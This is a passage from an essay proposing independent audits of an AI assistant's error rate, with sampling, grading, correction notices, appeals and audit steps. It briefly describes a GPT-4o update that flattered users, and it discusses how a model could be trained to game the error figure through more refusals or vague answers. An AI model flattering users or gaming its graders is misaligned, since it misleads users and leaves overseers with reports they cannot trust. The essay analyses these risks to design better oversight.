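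OpenAI has published an estimate of this type for harmful content. In July 2026 it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the sample excluded chats with images or other media, and all users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The Wren report also gives the size of each excluded group, so readers can work out how much those groups could change the result.

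If an assistant uses several models, the report should state what share of the responses each model produced. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT chose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's chart, 11.6% of the fast model's responses and 4.8% of the slower model's contained a major incorrect claim. If the slower model's share of responses rose from 20% to 50%, the combined rate would fall from 10.2% to 8.2%, even though neither model had improved.

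The definition of an error and the grader's instructions can affect the result more than the assistant does. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from medical consultations. Some notes described a physical examination even though the consultation took place by telephone. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then rejected every candidate it reasonably could. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained an error.

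Fox and colleagues then had the same model review a sample of the same candidates under a lenient instruction, and the share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The researchers published every prompt and model version so that anyone can repeat the count, and Wren's company should publish its own.

Giving two accuracy figures for Wren's grader is also more useful than giving one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with its AI grader on 75% of factual claims, and that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But readers can't correct an error rate using an agreement figure alone. If people judge 10% of claims to be wrong, a useless grader that marks every claim correct will agree with them 90% of the time.

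Wren's company counts an error as fixed only after someone outside the repair team has asked 50 reworded versions of the question and the error has not recurred. By the rule of three, the error would then probably occur for fewer than 6% of such rewordings. Amazon's repairs to Alexa would have failed this test because they stopped only the answers that testers had reported.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later, after many users had posted examples online. Dai and colleagues point out that posting examples works only for faults that make a popular post. They propose a permanent reporting channel whose operator groups similar reports and acts when a pattern appears. Wren's company could promise to investigate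 whenever 20 users report the same error in a week.

However, complaints can't measure how common errors are. The company upheld 14,000 complaints in a quarter with about 22 million faulty answers, or roughly one upheld complaint for every 1,500 of them.

The company also grades some of the last quarter's answers under both definitions, so that readers can compare the two quarters. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its forecasting method so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. Wren's fall from 6.6% to 5.4% is within the margin of error, so the company can't yet claim that the new model is more accurate.

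| Field | Past failure it answers | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers covered | Facebook gave researchers data that left out about half of its American users | Auditor, from the logs |
| Definition of an error | Pieces Technologies advertised equal limits for "critical" and "severe" errors, and buyers couldn't tell the two apart | The public can read and criticize it |
| Sampling plan | OpenAI advertised error reductions measured on prompts it had chosen for difficulty | Auditor; a vetted researcher with a separate random sample |
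| Grader | OpenAI estimated how many users were in crisis without giving its detector's error rates | Auditor; a vetted researcher with graded answers |
| Estimate | Workado advertised 98% accuracy from a test on the wrong kind of text | Auditor; a vetted researcher |
| Total answers affected | Meta publishes prevalence without total views | Auditor; a regulator that can demand traffic figures |
| Time to correction | Alexa stopped giving the reported answers but made similar errors elsewhere | The public, by asking about published errors again |
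| Complaints and appeals | Facebook made changes that reduced complaints, which flattered its proactive rate | Auditor; users can check their own cases |
| Changes since the last report | Meta loosened its hate speech rules, which broke the series | The public for definitions; auditor for models |
| Auditor's conclusion | EY judged Facebook by Facebook's own definitions | A regulator with access to the auditor's files |

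### Numbers, notice and appeal for an assistant

Most of the numbers in the Santa Clara Principles carry over to a report on an AI assistant. Complaints replace flags, and the grader's error rates in each language replace the accuracy rates of moderation software. The company reports errors it found before anyone complained, instead of mistakes that a platform reversed without an appeal. It should also count government demands to change or suppress answers and name the authority behind each one.

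The central number in a report on an AI assistant is how many of its answers were wrong. The assistant's maker has to estimate this number because it doesn't know which answers were wrong, whereas a platform can count the posts it removed because it made each decision. The Principles apply directly, though, when the company bans a user or the assistant refuses a request under a rule, since the company has then acted against someone who can object.

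"Notice" is harder to apply to an AI assistant because no post is removed and the person misled may never find out. A user who got the wrong drug dose may have closed the chat weeks before anyone found the error. When the company confirms a dangerous error, it can search its logs for other answers with the same fault and put a notice in those conversations. Under the Principles, the notice would quote the faulty passage, explain how the company found the error and how to contest the correction, and be written in the reader's language. It should also give the correct information and a source.

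A phone alert should say only that Wren has corrected an earlier answer, because someone else might see the screen. Alerts won't reach some people, such as users without accounts, users who deleted their chats, and a patient whose daughter asked the question. A searchable public list of confirmed errors would help some of them. Someone Wren falsely accused of a crime in a stranger's chat would probably never find out.

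An appeal works much as it does on a platform, with a new reviewer who knows the language and context. The Principles also call for giving users who flag content a log of their reports and the outcomes, which an assistant's maker could easily provide. People described in an answer should be able to complain too, even if they have never used the assistant.

A successful appeal has a less certain result with an AI assistant, though, because the developer can only make an error less likely to return, whereas a platform can restore a post exactly. The pressure for speed that worried the Santa Clara coalition could also lead the developer to block whole topics. The Wren report therefore gives the share of questions the assistant declined as well as the time taken to correct errors.

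### The audit, step by step

The auditor should be one that the company can't choose or dismiss. The audit then has five steps.

1. **Publish the commitment.** Before the quarter begins, the company publishes its claims, definition, sampling plan and grading instructions. During the quarter it commits to its logs with a nightly hash.
2. **Draw the records.** After the quarter, the auditor draws 2,000 random answers from the logs, and 300 of the company's own graded records to check for alterations.
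3. **Re-grade the answers.** Two people grade each answer without seeing the company's grade, and a third settles disagreements. The auditor announces beforehand that a gap of more than 1.7 percentage points between the two error rates, which chance would rarely produce, means a negative conclusion. The graders also note answers that they consider faulty but the company's definition allows.
4. **Test the logs for completeness.** The auditor's staff look in the logs for 300 test questions that they put to Wren through ordinary accounts during the quarter.
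5. **Publish the report unedited.** The auditor publishes on its own website on a date fixed in advance. The company may ask it to remove personal data and security details, and the auditor marks each removal and gives the reason.

The last step would clearly change current practice. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers mostly report audit results through their own system cards, which often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods.

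### Events that void the report

The same report can't support a claim about Wren indefinitely. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of AI systems that guess a speaker's age, recommends treating a safety certification as perishable because a provider can replace the model without notice. A claim should therefore name the exact service and the test date. The report on Wren should stop supporting claims about the current product if:

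- the company replaces the default model or sends many more questions to a different one
- it adds a major feature or substantially changes its safety filters
- many people start using Wren for a risky purpose that was rare during the quarter

IMDA lists similar events as reasons to update an info card, but exempts minor upgrades and cosmetic changes. After any of these events, the figures remain a valid record of January to March, but the company must stop advertising them until it has a new sample.

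Other discoveries mean that the figures were never reliable, and the company should withdraw the report altogether:

- the logs omit a type of conversation that the report claims to cover
- the records don't match the published hashes
- the company gave the auditor's accounts special treatment
- the auditor hid a financial tie to the company

An honest mistake may need only a dated correction. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test that it had misconfigured. It had published the scores 19 days earlier, and it recorded the correction in a public change log. Wren's company should also keep the old figure visible, and if the corrected figure contradicts a claim, the company should say so beside the claim.

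### Objections to the design

Checking accuracy requires strangers to read private conversations, some of them about illness or debt. In the specimen, people read about 9,500 of 400 million answers, or roughly one in 42,000. Software can remove names first, and graders can work on secure computers and see only as much of the chat as they need. Users can also opt out, although this may distort the estimate. If the 30 million answers to users who opted out had an error rate of 15%, perhaps because those people ask more medical questions, the rate for both groups together would be 6.1% instead of 5.4%. That distortion seems acceptable if it lets people refuse, as long as the report gives the number of excluded answers.

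The cost is a more serious problem for small companies, because the sample size they need hardly depends on how many users they have. A start-up whose assistant gives a million answers a quarter would need to grade almost as many of them as Wren's company does. But it could do without the AI grader. If people graded 2,000 random answers at ten minutes each, the work would take about 330 hours, and the margin of error at a rate of 5.4% would be one percentage point. With 500 answers, the work would take about 80 hours and the margin would be two points.

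(The main benefit of an AI grader is that it can cheaply check for sudden changes every week.)

The requirements in the toolkit for the Santa Clara Principles vary with a company's maturity, based on factors such as the number of users, time in the market and capitalization. A similar scale would work here, with an exception for dangerous uses. For example, a three-person company that sells a drug-dose assistant to hospitals should still meet the full standard.

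People also disagree about what is true. No definition will settle whether a tax cut "worked", and even specialists differ on many medical answers. The company can report disputed answers separately. If its graders disagreed on another 4% of answers, the error rate would be 5.4% with those answers counted as correct and 9.4% with them counted as errors. Letting the company write the definition reduces the legal risk from American limits on compelled speech, but it also lets the company choose a lenient one. The auditor therefore counts the faults that the definition leaves out, which affect 1.9% of answers in the specimen.

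Once a figure matters, developers will train their models to improve it, and the easiest way is to answer fewer questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. Their accuracy was similar, at 22% and 24%, but the first declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second declined 1% and got 75% wrong. If Wren declined the hardest tenth of its questions, where its error rate was 30%, its overall rate would fall from 5.4% to 2.7% even though its remaining answers were no better. The report would show this as a jump in declined questions.

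A company could also train Wren to give answers, such as vague ones, that the AI grader rarely marks as wrong. The auditor's human graders give some protection against this. Drawing new answers from real use every quarter also keeps developers from preparing for a fixed set of questions. Neither measure would stop Wren from becoming accurate but unhelpful, so a buyer would still need to test whether its answers are useful.

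The report would contain no model weights, training data or methods, but its figures on topics and languages could show rivals where demand is growing, so companies may object that it would expose trade secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor answered this objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that the market is too concentrated and that consumers would gain if rivals could build competing products more easily. A company with a better reason for secrecy could publish rounded figures and give the exact ones to the auditor. Grading instructions seem safe to publish, since OpenAI published the exact prompts it used to grade GPT-5 on two public sets of factual questions.

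The hardest objection to answer is that such reports may reassure people without informing them. Bommasani and colleagues describe the concern that platforms use transparency reports as marketing material. Wren's company could put "independently audited" on its home page and leave the missed target in a table that few users open. Requiring any advertisement that mentions the audit to give the error rate and the missed targets would make it harder to mislead users this way.

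Breakdowns that the company didn't choose also help. After EU law required platforms to report how many moderators they had for each language, X reported more than 2,000 for English and at most two for each of seven others, including Dutch, Italian and Polish. A total for all languages would have hidden this, just as Wren's overall 5.4% would hide the 11% in Finnish.
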